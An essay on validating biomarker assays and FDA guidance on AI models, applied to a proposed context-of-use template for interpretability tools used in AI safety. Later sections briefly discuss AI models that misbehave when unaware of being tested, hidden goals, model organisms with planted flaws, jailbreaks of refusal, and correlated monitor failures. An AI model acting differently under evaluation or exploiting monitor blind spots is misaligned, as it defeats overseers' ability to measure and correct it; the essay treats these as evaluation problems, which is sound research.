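### What a laboratory can test depends on the class of assay

Cummings and colleagues distinguish five classes of assay, mainly by whether the laboratory has something to calibrate against.

A definitive quantitative assay has a reference standard that fully represents the biomarker. The laboratory prepares samples of known concentration, called calibrators, records the instrument's response to each and fits a curve, which it then uses to find the concentration in a patient's sample. Fernández-Metzler, Quadrini and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and promise of pharmacodynamic biomarkers*, describe how this works for small molecules. Chemists make a copy of the molecule containing heavier atoms, which behaves like the natural one but has a different mass. The laboratory can therefore add known amounts of the copy to real blood and tell it apart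 from the natural molecule already there.

For most proteins, laboratories can only use a relative quantitative assay. They typically use antibodies that bind to the protein and produce a signal, as in the common test ELISA. The calibrators contain protein made by engineered cells, whereas the protein in a patient's blood may have folded differently, lost a piece or stuck to another molecule. Laboratories can check how well the assay recovers protein they add to a sample, but this shows only relative accuracy.

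Laboratories can check for the mismatch by testing parallelism. The laboratory dilutes a patient's sample several times and multiplies each reading by its dilution factor. Readings of 80 undiluted, 40 at twofold dilution and 20 at fourfold all correct to 80, so the patient's protein behaves like the calibrator. Readings of 80, 56 and 40 correct to 80, 112 and 160. The standard deviation of these corrected values is 34% of their mean, above the 30% limit that Cummings and colleagues report, so the laboratory cannot trust the assay to give a concentration.

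A quasi-quantitative assay gives a number on a continuous scale but has no calibration standard. Cummings and colleagues' example is an ELISA for nucleosomes, fragments of packaged DNA that dying cells release, which can show whether a cancer drug is killing cells. The kit came with a positive control but no standard, so the readings were the amount of light each sample absorbed. The control was of limited value because it was dissolved in buffer, not blood. The laboratory therefore concentrated on samples like those it would receive in the trial. It added nucleosomes to serum and plasma to see how long they lasted, and planned to remeasure samples from up to six patients to see whether the results agreed. In clinical use, the readings were useful for showing a drug's effect and for predicting who would respond to chemotherapy.

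The remaining two classes are qualitative. An ordinal assay assigns a grade, as when a pathologist scores the staining of a tumour sample, and a nominal assay answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a gene product is present.

The table shows the main characteristics that Cummings and colleagues recommend testing in each class. Bias is systematic error, precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and accuracy includes both. Specificity is the ability to measure the biomarker without interference from other substances. Dilution linearity means the laboratory can dilute a sample that is too concentrated and still get the right answer.

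| Characteristic | Definitive quantitative | Relative quantitative | Quasi-quantitative | Qualitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specificity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dilution linearity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parallelism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

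A "no" for accuracy means that nobody has a true value to compare the assay's results with, so the assay may still be accurate. The purpose determines how thoroughly a laboratory should test an assay, but the assay's class limits what testing can establish. More runs of the nucleosome assay would have given a better estimate of its precision, but they couldn't have shown whether it was accurate.

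### Pass marks

The industry has fixed limits for assays that measure drug concentrations. Repeated measurements of a test sample should vary by less than 15%, or 20% at the lowest concentration the assay can quantify. For biomarkers, Cummings and colleagues give default limits of 25%, or 30% at the lowest concentration, and laboratories can depart from them case by case.

Laboratories also check each run of patients' samples by including quality-control samples of known concentration. For a drug assay, they accept the run if the results for at least four out of six of these are within 15% of the known value, which is called the 4:6:15 rule. Biomarker laboratories often use a 4:6:*X* rule and choose the percentage *X* themselves.

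Cummings and colleagues advise against it. If two of the six controls can miss the limit in an acceptable run, a third of the patients' results may miss it too, and nobody will know which third. Some arithmetic makes the rule look worse still. Let *q* be the probability that any one reading falls within the limit, and assume that the readings are independent. The probability that a run passes is

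$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=4}^{6} \binom{6}{k} q^k (1-q)^{6-k}$$

A good assay that meets the limit 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9) passes 98% of its runs, but one that misses the limit 40% of the time still passes 54%.

They prefer to set a limit on total error, which combines bias with random variation, and to estimate what share of future readings will fall within it. A French pharmaceutical society has developed a graph for this, called an accuracy profile. An assay might read 10% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. Each figure would satisfy a 15% limit by itself. Together they mean that 95% of readings will lie between about 10% below the true value and 30% above it, and that about 7% will be more than 25% too high. A user can decide whether that is tolerable more easily than with a pass under the 4:6:*X* rule.

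Qualitative assays have no percentage error, so laboratories test them on specimens whose status they know. Cummings and colleagues cite a standards institute's advice to use at least 50 positive and 50 negative specimens over 10 to 20 days, unless the manufacturer has supplied validation data. Even an assay that correctly identified all 50 positives could have a true miss rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. That rate may be good enough for sorting patients into groups for an exploratory analysis, but hardly for ruling out a dangerous condition.

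### Who writes the statement?

All of this assumes that the laboratory knows the purpose. Often it doesn't, according to Cowan, Kunz and colleagues (2024), in *A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use statement*. The Forum brings together scientists from drug companies and contract laboratories. Its template for a context-of-use statement has six parts, where the FDA's own form has only a category and a use:

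- **Identity:** which biomarker, including which form of the molecule.
- **Category:** one of the BEST categories, or another such as target engagement (whether the drug reaches the molecule it is meant to act on).
- **Purpose:** why the team wants the measurement and how it will analyse the data.
- **Biological context:** normal levels, and how much they vary within and between people.
- **Expected change:** how far treatment should move the biomarker, or the cut-off for a decision.
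- **Impact:** which decisions depend on the result, and the risk to patients, to the business and with regulators.

One of the Forum's examples is a safety biomarker for liver failure. Healthy volunteers have less than 1 micromole per litre in their plasma, varying by 30% within a person, and trial participants who exceed 2 have to stop taking the drug. A laboratory needs these figures, not just the description "safety biomarker for liver failure", to work out that its assay must be most reliable around 2. An assay that reads 25% too low would put a participant whose true level is 2.5 at about 1.9, leaving that person on the drug.

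Cowan and colleagues insist that the statement come from whoever requests the data, such as a clinician or the head of a project team, because that person knows what decision is at stake and how large a change would affect it. The laboratory scientist, who knows what the instruments can do, is responsible for turning the statement into a choice of assay, a set of experiments and pass marks. The two then discuss the plan until they agree. Without a statement, laboratories have tended to fall back on their standard procedures for measuring drugs, which the Forum considers a mistake. If intellectual property prevents a company from telling a contract laboratory everything, the company has to confirm for itself that the assay is suitable.

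Like the FDA's order of submissions, the rule also makes it harder to choose a purpose afterwards to suit the method.

The Forum wants a context-of-use statement even when a team is only screening for unknown biomarkers, and wants the requester to revise it as the project changes. An unchanged assay can become unfit for purpose when someone starts using its results for a bigger decision.

### Fifteen runs or five

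Cowan and colleagues work through two similar requests that lead to very different validation plans. Both requests concern proteins that should change in response to a drug, both are for exploratory endpoints in a trial, and both use an antibody-based assay.

| | Blood protein | Urine protein |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the drug reach its target? | Could this protein show a response in diabetic kidney disease? |
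| How the team uses the numbers | Concentrations go into a model of dose and effect | Average change from baseline, drug against placebo |
| Decisions | Helps decide on doses and whether to continue development | None that rests on this biomarker alone |
| Comparisons | Across a four-year study and later trials | Within a one-year study |
| Class of assay | Relative quantitative | Quasi-quantitative |
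| Precision | 20–30% variation between runs is acceptable | No pass mark |
| Sample stability | Up to five years | At least three months |
| Validation | 15 runs in about 8 working days | 5 runs in 3 working days |

Risk to patients explains little of this gap, since it is low for the blood protein and absent for the urine protein. The business and regulatory risks differ more, because the blood results could help keep a drug in development. But much of the extra work is needed because of how the team will use the results.

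For the blood protein, the team needs actual concentrations for its model, so the laboratory has to show parallelism and test whether another molecule that binds the protein in the bloodstream distorts the reading. The urine study needs only the ratio between two readings. An assay that reads 30% too low both before and after treatment still gives the right ratio. This works only if the error stays the same, so the plan requires the laboratory to measure all of one patient's samples in the same run. The blood study can't do that because it has four years of samples to compare. Its laboratory has to keep a stock of reference material, check each new batch of reagents against the last and show that the protein stays stable in frozen samples.

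The urine plan also saves work by relying on the kit manufacturer's manual for evidence of specificity. That is a reasonable risk while nobody bases a decision on the results. If the protein looked promising and the company wanted to use it to choose doses, the manual would no longer be enough. Cowan and colleagues offer the two cases as illustrations of how to scale validation. They do not report whether the lighter plan misled anyone, so the cases are not evidence that the amount of validation was right for each purpose.

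### The argument over the FDA's guidance

In January 2025 the FDA issued a guidance on biomarker assays that ran to less than three pages. The European Bioanalysis Forum quickly objected that it made no reference to context of use and that it directed laboratories to M10, an international drug-measurement standard that explicitly excludes biomarkers. Stephen Lowes describes the dispute in *FDA Guidance for Industry on Bioanalytical Method Validation (BMV) for Biomarkers* (2025), a blog post from IQVIA, a company that runs contract laboratories.

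The second objection rests on a practical difference between drugs and biomarkers. A drug is normally absent from the body until someone takes it, so a laboratory can add a known amount of the pure drug to blank plasma and check whether the assay detects it. A biomarker is already in the plasma, often in several forms, and its level varies from person to person. Lowes also thinks fixed pass marks are poorly suited to biomarkers, because the precision an assay needs depends on the size of change that would affect a decision. The requirement can therefore be stricter or looser than the usual 15% limit, which would be too generous for an assay meant to detect a 10% change in one patient.

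Lowes can think of only one counterargument, that the FDA may have taken context of use for granted because all laboratory measurement should suit its purpose. This argument has some merit. BioAgilytix's *Why is Biomarker Assay Validation Different from that of Pharmacokinetic Assays?* points out that the 2025 text called for "a fit-for-purpose approach" to deciding how much validation an assay needs. IQVIA reports that opinion was split at a closed meeting of contract laboratories, where some attendees appreciated the clarity of the reference to M10.

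The FDA reissued the guidance in April 2026 without resolving either complaint. The new version, *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers* (2026), never uses the phrase "context of use". It still makes M10 the starting point, especially for antibody-based assays and chromatography (which separates a sample into its components), while acknowledging that M10 does not cover biomarkers. The FDA accepts that parts of M10 may not apply and asks companies to justify any departures in their validation reports.

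The guidance does scale validation to purpose, but it describes only two levels. If a company wants to use biomarker data as pivotal evidence of safety or effectiveness, or to support the dosing instructions on a label, the FDA expects full validation as M10 describes it. For internal decisions, such as whether to continue with a drug, the company does as much validation as it thinks appropriate. Both of the Forum's cases probably fall at the internal level, where the guidance would not help a company choose between 15 runs and five because it leaves out context of use. By contrast, a later Forum paper, *European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation on embracing a context-of-use-driven scientific validation*, examines where even work that starts from M10 could benefit from leaner validation, such as in early development.

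### Which class does a sparse dictionary belong to?

A sparse dictionary measures a feature on a continuous scale. For example, it might give a reading of 7.2 for a feature labelled "flattery" on one of a model's replies. Nobody has reference texts that contain known amounts of flattery, so laboratories can't draw a calibration curve. In the scheme that Cummings and colleagues use, the dictionary is closest to a quasi-quantitative assay, like the nucleosome test, which gives readings of absorbed light. Fernández-Metzler and colleagues describe the same difficulty in flow cytometry, which measures individual cells as they pass through a laser beam. Laboratories have no true reference cells to calibrate against.

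Researchers can imitate a calibrator by adding the feature's direction to a model's activations at a known strength and checking whether the dictionary recovers that strength, much as a laboratory adds a known amount of protein to blood. But the added direction comes from the dictionary, so a good result would show that the encoder and decoder are consistent with each other, but not whether the model uses that direction when it flatters someone.

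Precision, sensitivity, specificity and range can all be tested in this class. Precision is easy to overrate, because a fixed dictionary gives the same number every time it receives the same activations. A more informative test would be to train a second dictionary from a different random start and see whether a matching feature appears and responds to the same texts. The second dictionary is roughly equivalent to a new batch of antibodies in an ELISA.

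Accuracy can't be established without a standard. A reading of 7.2 doesn't mean twice as much flattery as 3.6, and a 7.2 from another dictionary may mean something different. Comparisons within one dictionary are safer, as with the urine protein. A researcher could test whether the feature became more active after a round of training, provided that the dictionary fits the model equally well before and after, so that the errors cancel.

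Researchers often set a threshold and report only whether a feature is active. That turns the reading into a yes-or-no assay, which needs positive and negative specimens, so someone has to establish by other means which replies were flattering. For biomarkers that lack a true value to compare with, Piccoli and Sauer suggest that the clinical outcome may serve as one. For a dictionary, the outcome would be what the model does. Cummings and colleagues add that assays with few testable characteristics may have the greatest need to enter clinical trials early, because their validation can't be completed, or sometimes begun, anywhere else.

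## How has context of use been applied to computer models and AI?

Engineers and regulators have extended context of use from laboratory assays to software, beginning with simulations of medical devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a standard for these simulations, V&V 40. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the standard's main ideas to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

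### Simulating a hip implant

V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the software's predictions with real-world measurements. ASME had physics-based models in mind, such as a simulation of the forces on an implant.

Suppose a company makes a hip implant in 12 sizes and wants to know whether any of them will crack after years of walking. In V&V 40, this is the question of interest, meaning the decision or concern that the model helps to address. The context of use is the model's role in answering that question. The company might simulate all 12 sizes to find the weakest and then test that one on a machine, or it might rely on the simulation alone.

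These two plans differ in model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk combines model influence (how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad a wrong decision would be). The consequence is the same under either plan, because a cracked implant means another operation, but the model's influence is much greater when nobody tests the implant on a machine.

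The company then sets credibility goals, which are targets for how strong the evidence about each part of the simulation must be. A higher model risk calls for stricter goals. For validation, the company might require the simulated strain to be within 10% of the strain measured on a real implant, or within 5% if no machine test will follow (both figures are invented). The measurements must also be relevant to the context of use, so good agreement for a patient standing still is weak support for a prediction about walking.

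This reasoning is similar to the inequality for biomarkers. Decision consequence corresponds to the harm *H*, and model influence is similar to *m*, the share of the harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. But model risk doesn't account for the benefit *B*, so a very useful model gets the same rating as a slightly useful one.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft sets out seven steps and illustrates the first three with an invented product, Drug A. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify such people so that they can go home.

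In step 1, the company defines the question of interest: which participants are at low enough risk to skip the hospital stay? In step 2, it defines the context of use, which consists of the model's role and scope. The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, using laboratory values and other characteristics recorded at the start. Its scope is that its output alone determines who stays. If other evidence would also be used, the company would have to state that here.

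Step 3 is to assess the model risk. Influence is high because nothing else informs the decision. Consequence is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby. The model risk is therefore high.

In step 4 the company plans how to show that the model's output is credible. The plan describes the model, its training and the data behind it, and how the company will test it. The test data must be independent of the data used to build the model, and could come from a different trial or health system. The FDA also wants a confidence interval on every performance figure, and an account of how well the reference method used to supply the right answers performs. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA may want very little of this for some low-risk models and all of it, or more, for high-risk ones.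 It strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency early.

The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, including any departures from the plan. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use. If it isn't, the company can test it more rigorously, give it more data, add controls that limit the risk or try another kind of model. It can also bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, in which case the existing results may be enough. Otherwise it has to revise or abandon the context of use.

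As with biomarkers, the FDA sets no pass mark. It also excludes AI used to discover drugs from the draft. It doesn't explain why, but a bad suggestion at that stage would still have to pass laboratory tests and trials before it reached a patient.

### One model, three levels of risk

The Drug A model could be used in less risky ways. The table shows two of them alongside the FDA's version.

| Use of the model's predictions | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
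|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays in hospital. The predictions help staff choose which spare blood samples to study first. | Low | Low | Low |
| Participants go home only if an established blood test clears them and the model agrees. | Low | High | Medium |
| The model alone decides who goes home. | High | High | High |

Suppose the trial has 1,000 participants, 50 of whom will have the reaction. The company believes that the model catches 90% of them, and the blood test is known to catch 80%. With the model alone, five people would go home and have the reaction there, compared with ten with the test alone. If both have to clear a participant and their errors are unrelated, the number would fall to one.

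If the company is wrong and the model catches only half, the model alone would send 25 of the 50 home. If the blood test also had to clear people, five would be sent home. Even if the model missed everyone the test missed, that would rise only to ten, the same as with the test alone. An error in the company's estimate does far more harm when the model decides alone, which is why the FDA expects stronger evidence for that use.

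In this example, changing only the model's influence moves the model between medium and high risk. It reaches low risk because the decision changes too. Under the FDA's scheme, a company rates the consequence of the decision regardless of how it will use the model, so adding other evidence can't make a dangerous decision count as low risk.

The FDA's second example has the same result. A manufacturer uses an AI camera system to check the fill level in every vial of Drug B, an injectable medicine, and staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. The FDA considers the AI system's influence low because of the sampling, and rates the risk medium.

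The low rating for influence is debatable. Sampling would probably reveal a fault that affected the whole batch. But if one vial in a batch of 10,000 is underfilled and staff measure 50, they have a 0.5% chance of picking it. The camera system is almost the only check for that kind of error. The FDA acknowledges that assessing model risk takes judgement, and here the rating depends on which kind of error the assessor considers.

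### Still a draft

The FDA has apparently neither finalised nor revised the guidance. In June 2026 its website still had the January 2025 version, marked "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the new and revised drafts its drug centre planned for the year, included one on AI in drug manufacturing but no new version of this one. The centre later added another AI guidance to its plans, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

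The delay has come despite plenty of material to work from. The drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and an earlier discussion paper drew over 800 comments. Staff changes may be slowing the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, the draft's listed contact for the drug centre, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

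### Reading liver biopsies

In December 2025, the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH through the Biomarker Qualification Program, making it the first AI drug development tool the agency has qualified. The approved context of use covers trials in MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to liver failure or cancer.

Pathologists judge whether a drug for MASH works by scoring small samples of liver. The usual system gives 0 to 3 points for fat, 0 to 3 for inflammation, 0 to 2 for swollen cells (called ballooning) and 0 to 4 for scarring. A single point can determine whether someone may join a trial or counts as having improved. Pathologists often disagree, so trials have several experts score the samples independently, which is slow. AIM-NASH scores the same four features from an image of the sample.

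*A New Path Forward*, a post by the tool's maker, PathAI, gives the context of use. In phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, the tool may "aid pathologist review of liver biopsies" when deciding who can enrol and when assessing primary and secondary endpoints for accelerated approval. The FDA grants accelerated approval on early evidence, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better.

The pathologist looks at the whole image and the tool's scores, then accepts or rejects the scores. The FDA states that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a similar context of use in February 2025. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) also restricts which scanner can produce the images. This condition is sensible because another scanner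 might change the colours or sharpness.

PathAI seems to have started with a bolder description of its tool. The title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* presents a machine-learning model's scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint". The qualified use still includes trial endpoints, but the tool now assists the pathologist who determines the score.

### How the FDA judged AIM-NASH

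The FDA's announcement summarizes the evidence in one sentence, without figures. Pathologists who used AIM-NASH came about as close to a group of experts' consensus score for each biopsy as individual pathologists normally do. This comparison follows the principle in the draft guidance that a company should test the person and the model together.

For scarring, PathAI reports "non-inferiority" to the average individual pathologist. To show non-inferiority, a study must rule out that the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and pathologists working alone match the consensus on 70% of biopsies while those using the tool match it on 69%. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the tool passes. With fewer biopsies, the interval might run from 8 points worse to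 6 points better, and the tool would fail despite the same 69% match rate.

These comparisons show that AIM-NASH helps people produce the scores experts would give, but not that a better score means a longer life. The FDA could set that question aside because trials already relied on the scores, and the tool is a new way of measuring them. If the tool detected scarring that the experts had overlooked, the comparison would count that as a mistake, as with creatinine in the kidney studies.

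The FDA hopes that AIM-NASH will standardise scoring, which it can do only if pathologists sometimes accept a score they wouldn't have given themselves. If they rejected every score they disagreed with, the results would vary as much as before. So the tool must have real influence to be worth using, even though the pathologist's right to reject a score looks like a way of keeping model influence low. Its influence depends on how often pathologists defer to it, which the context of use doesn't specify.

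Qualification took more than five years. According to a timeline that PathAI gave the EMA, the company first met the FDA about the tool on 28 January 2020 and submitted its letter of intent on 30 April. The FDA announced its decision on 8 December 2025. Meanwhile, doctors renamed the disease from NASH to MASH, and PathAI (2025) now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist.

### Checking outputs and checking explanations

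In all these cases, someone can check the model's answers. Trial staff can observe whether a participant given Drug A has the reaction, a technician can measure the liquid in a vial, and pathologists can score a biopsy without software. The tests in the FDA's draft depend on these checks, because the company has to show how well the model's predictions agree with observed data.

In the draft, the FDA recognises that it may be hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions, and asks companies to describe the model's architecture, inputs and parameters. But it doesn't ask for evidence that any explanation of the model's reasoning is correct. A company could complete all seven steps with a model that nobody understands, if its predictions were good enough for the stated use.

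Interpretability tools are supposed to supply that kind of explanation. Suppose a researcher claims that a language model uses a feature to determine how warmly to praise a user's poem. Part of this claim can be tested like the Drug A model, by checking whether the feature's activity predicts which replies are flattering. But the feature might predict flattery only because it responds to poetry and the model tends to flatter poets. To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researcher has to change it and see whether the replies change, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California.

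Researchers could check AIM-NASH against pathologists' readings of the same slides. No one can read a large model's activations well enough to provide a similar reference for interpretability tools. The closest substitute is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Researchers know what the flaw is but not how the model represents it, so they can more easily check whether a tool finds the flaw than whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

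## What would a context-of-use statement for an interpretability tool say?

Nobody appears to have published a context-of-use scheme for interpretability tools, but researchers have argued since at least 2017 that the evidence for an explanation should match what people claim about it. Their proposals contain much of what such a scheme would need.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three ways to evaluate an explanation. Ideally, the intended users test it on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Researchers can also give ordinary people a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from the explanation. The least expensive method involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as sparsity. A sparse dictionary's training score is one such stand-in.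 Doshi-Velez and Kim say the evaluation has to match the claim, so a good score on a stand-in can't show that an explanation helps doctors.

They also imagined a huge table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well small decision trees help doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. That description is nearly a context of use because it specifies the tool, the users, the task and the population.

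Later work compared explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray shows fractures and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither shows whether the patient is healthy. On this view, "debugging" is too vague a purpose for an explanation method, whereas finding out whether an image classifier recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them is specific enough to test.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, makes a similar argument about language models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and measuring progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the problem researchers ultimately care about. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, add that researchers should name their audience and the decisions they hope to support. An engineer debugging one application needs explanations of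 particular errors, whereas an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. The paper also calls for comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting, because researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with other interpretability methods.

However, success on a proxy task can mislead. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such success supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They give the example of classifiers built on sparse dictionaries, which failed when the data changed.

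They sort claims by three levels of causal question, using refusal as an example. Let *h* be a model's activations at one layer, and let *y* be whether the model refuses a request.

- **Association:** *h* predicts *y*. A researcher can then say that refusal is readable from this layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention:** setting *h* to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).
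- **Counterfactual:** the model has already given a harmful answer, and the researcher asks whether it would have refused had *h* been different. A sound answer to this applies to that one case.

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. A typical case is using "encodes" to describe only a correlation. The figure is rough because a language model made the main ratings, and the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9% when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also caution that such verbs are often just convention and that the findings may be sound.

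A context-of-use statement would settle part of the disagreement over proxies. Someone with a proxy result could state it for the conditions tested, and would need the causal argument only to extend it to other conditions. Safety uses nearly always require extending it, because users write prompts that nobody has tried.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to list the assumptions behind any causal claim, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions are wrong. For a sparse dictionary, one assumption is that its features are the model's own units rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations. They cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. None of the ten papers they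 examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a further 30, but the raters saw only those papers' abstracts and publication details, which are poor evidence of what sections a paper has.

The most detailed guide for sparse dictionaries comes from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, who reviewed 138 studies. They grade the evidence for four kinds of claim:

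| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's label is right | Selected texts that activate it | The label predicts activity on new texts, with and without the concept | The label also holds up on hard cases and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts something | Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | The result generalises, and competing methods had the same labels |
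| The feature has a role in the model's computation | It is active alongside others, or behaviour changes in a test without controls | A targeted change has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Fair comparisons, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

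The control for reconstruction error matters because a dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly. If a researcher changes a feature and puts the rebuilt activations back into the model, its behaviour may change because of what the dictionary lost. The solution is to add only the change in the features to the original activations *x*:

$$x' = x + D(z' - z)$$

Here *D* contains the features' directions, and *z* and *z′* are their activities before and after the edit. The edit leaves anything the dictionary does not capture unchanged.

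This guide grades evidence by what people claim but leaves out what happens if they are wrong, so it requires no more evidence from a company releasing a model than from a researcher choosing an experiment.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, come closest to a context-of-use scheme. They complain that methods have "unclear intended uses", which makes them hard to compare. Their protocol starts by fixing the model, the layers, the behaviour of interest and the criteria for success. Researchers then compare the method with simple baselines and report on five qualities:

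- whether the method credits the right components
- how much of the behaviour those components explain
- whether the results are stable
- whether the components really cause the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use the explanation

Barez and colleagues think a strong method should do well on all five, but concede that measuring them all may take too many resources and that pass marks may be arbitrary. Laboratories face the same resource constraint, and they decide how much to test an assay based on its purpose. The protocol's priorities vary by method but not by the decision being made.

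### A template with nine fields

The template below adds the decision and its risks. It is new, and no regulator or AI company has adopted it. It combines the FDA's form, the European Bioanalysis Forum's template and the V&V 40 approach to risk with the proposals above.

| Field | What to write | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The dictionary, its size and training data, the features used and any threshold | The scanner the EMA requires for AIM-NASH |
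| Model and layer | The exact release of the model, and where the tool reads or changes activations | The fluid or tissue sampled |
| Category of use | One of the four categories described below | The BEST category |
| Decision served | Who will act on the result, and how | The question of interest in V&V 40 |
| Population | The kinds of prompts covered, and any other models | Healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials |
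| Used alongside | Other checks, and what happens when they disagree | Standard kidney tests |
| Performance required | Error rates, repeatability and the simpler method to beat | An assay's pass marks |
| Excluded uses | Tempting uses that the evidence doesn't cover | The kidney panel's exclusion of decisions about individuals |
| Events that end validity | Changes after which someone must repeat the tests | A new batch of antibodies |

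The tool's context-of-use statement needs this much detail because small differences in method can change the result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their experiments differed.

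To describe the decision, the user has to say which reading leads to which action, not just write "monitoring" or "safety". As with the kidney panel, using an alarm to prompt further checks requires less evidence than using a normal reading as a reason to relax.

The required performance should include repeatability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives sparse autoencoders a failing mark for reproducibility, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. A user could require a matching feature to appear in, say, four out of five dictionaries trained from different random starts. Repeatability across dictionaries matters less if the user needs only one particular dictionary to keep working.

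The last field is less necessary in medicine. Human kidneys work much the same way from year to year, but a company may retrain its model several times a year, and each release can change the activations the dictionary takes as input. Other events matter too, such as new instructions to the model, a new language among its users, or a serious miss that other checks reveal.

### Four categories of use

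The BEST categories describe what a biomarker indicates about a patient, so they don't transfer directly. For interpretability tools, it makes more sense to sort uses by what people do with the result:

- **Suggesting hypotheses:** the tool produces ideas that researchers then test by other means.
- **Detecting a known concept:** someone decides in advance what to look for, and the tool reports whether it is present.
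- **Steering:** someone changes a model's activations to change its behaviour.
- **Supporting an audit or safety case:** the tool's result serves as evidence for a conclusion about the whole model.

As in the FDA's draft guidance on AI, the risk depends on how much the tool influences the decision and on the consequence of a wrong decision, so the category alone doesn't determine it. The grid shows where some typical uses fall.

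| | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low consequence** | Suggesting hypotheses: choosing the next experiment | Detecting: counting how often a concept appears in a research dataset |
| **High consequence** | Detecting: adding alerts to a monitoring system that already works<br>Steering: releasing an edited model that has passed the usual tests | Steering: suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, to measure how it would behave otherwise<br>Supporting a safety case: releasing a model because the tool found no hidden goal |

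Uses in the top left are low risk, those in the bottom right are high risk, and the other two groups are in between.

The two steering uses differ in what people can check. A company that edits a model to flatter users less can test the edited model like any other. It may be unclear why the edit works, but the decision to release the model rests mainly on the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the edit was part of the test. If such an edit also makes a model misbehave in ways it otherwise wouldn't, or suppresses only some of the awareness, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be wrong, and people could hardly detect the error from that rate alone.

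An audit can also give a tool little influence, as in Potts's proposal to use such tools to support teams that try to make a model misbehave. If the tool points a team towards a possible weakness and the team then triggers the bad behaviour, the behaviour is the evidence, so nobody has to trust the tool's description of the mechanism.

These placements are judgements, and someone who wants to use a tool has an incentive to describe its influence as low. The field for other checks provides some protection. A second monitor adds little if it fails on the same conversations as the first, so a reviewer can ask whether the listed checks would catch the tool's mistakes.

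### Repairing a bad statement

The statement "This dictionary finds deception features" has several of the faults on the FDA's list, including a missing category, population and decision. A reader might therefore take it as support for anything from a quick experiment to a release.

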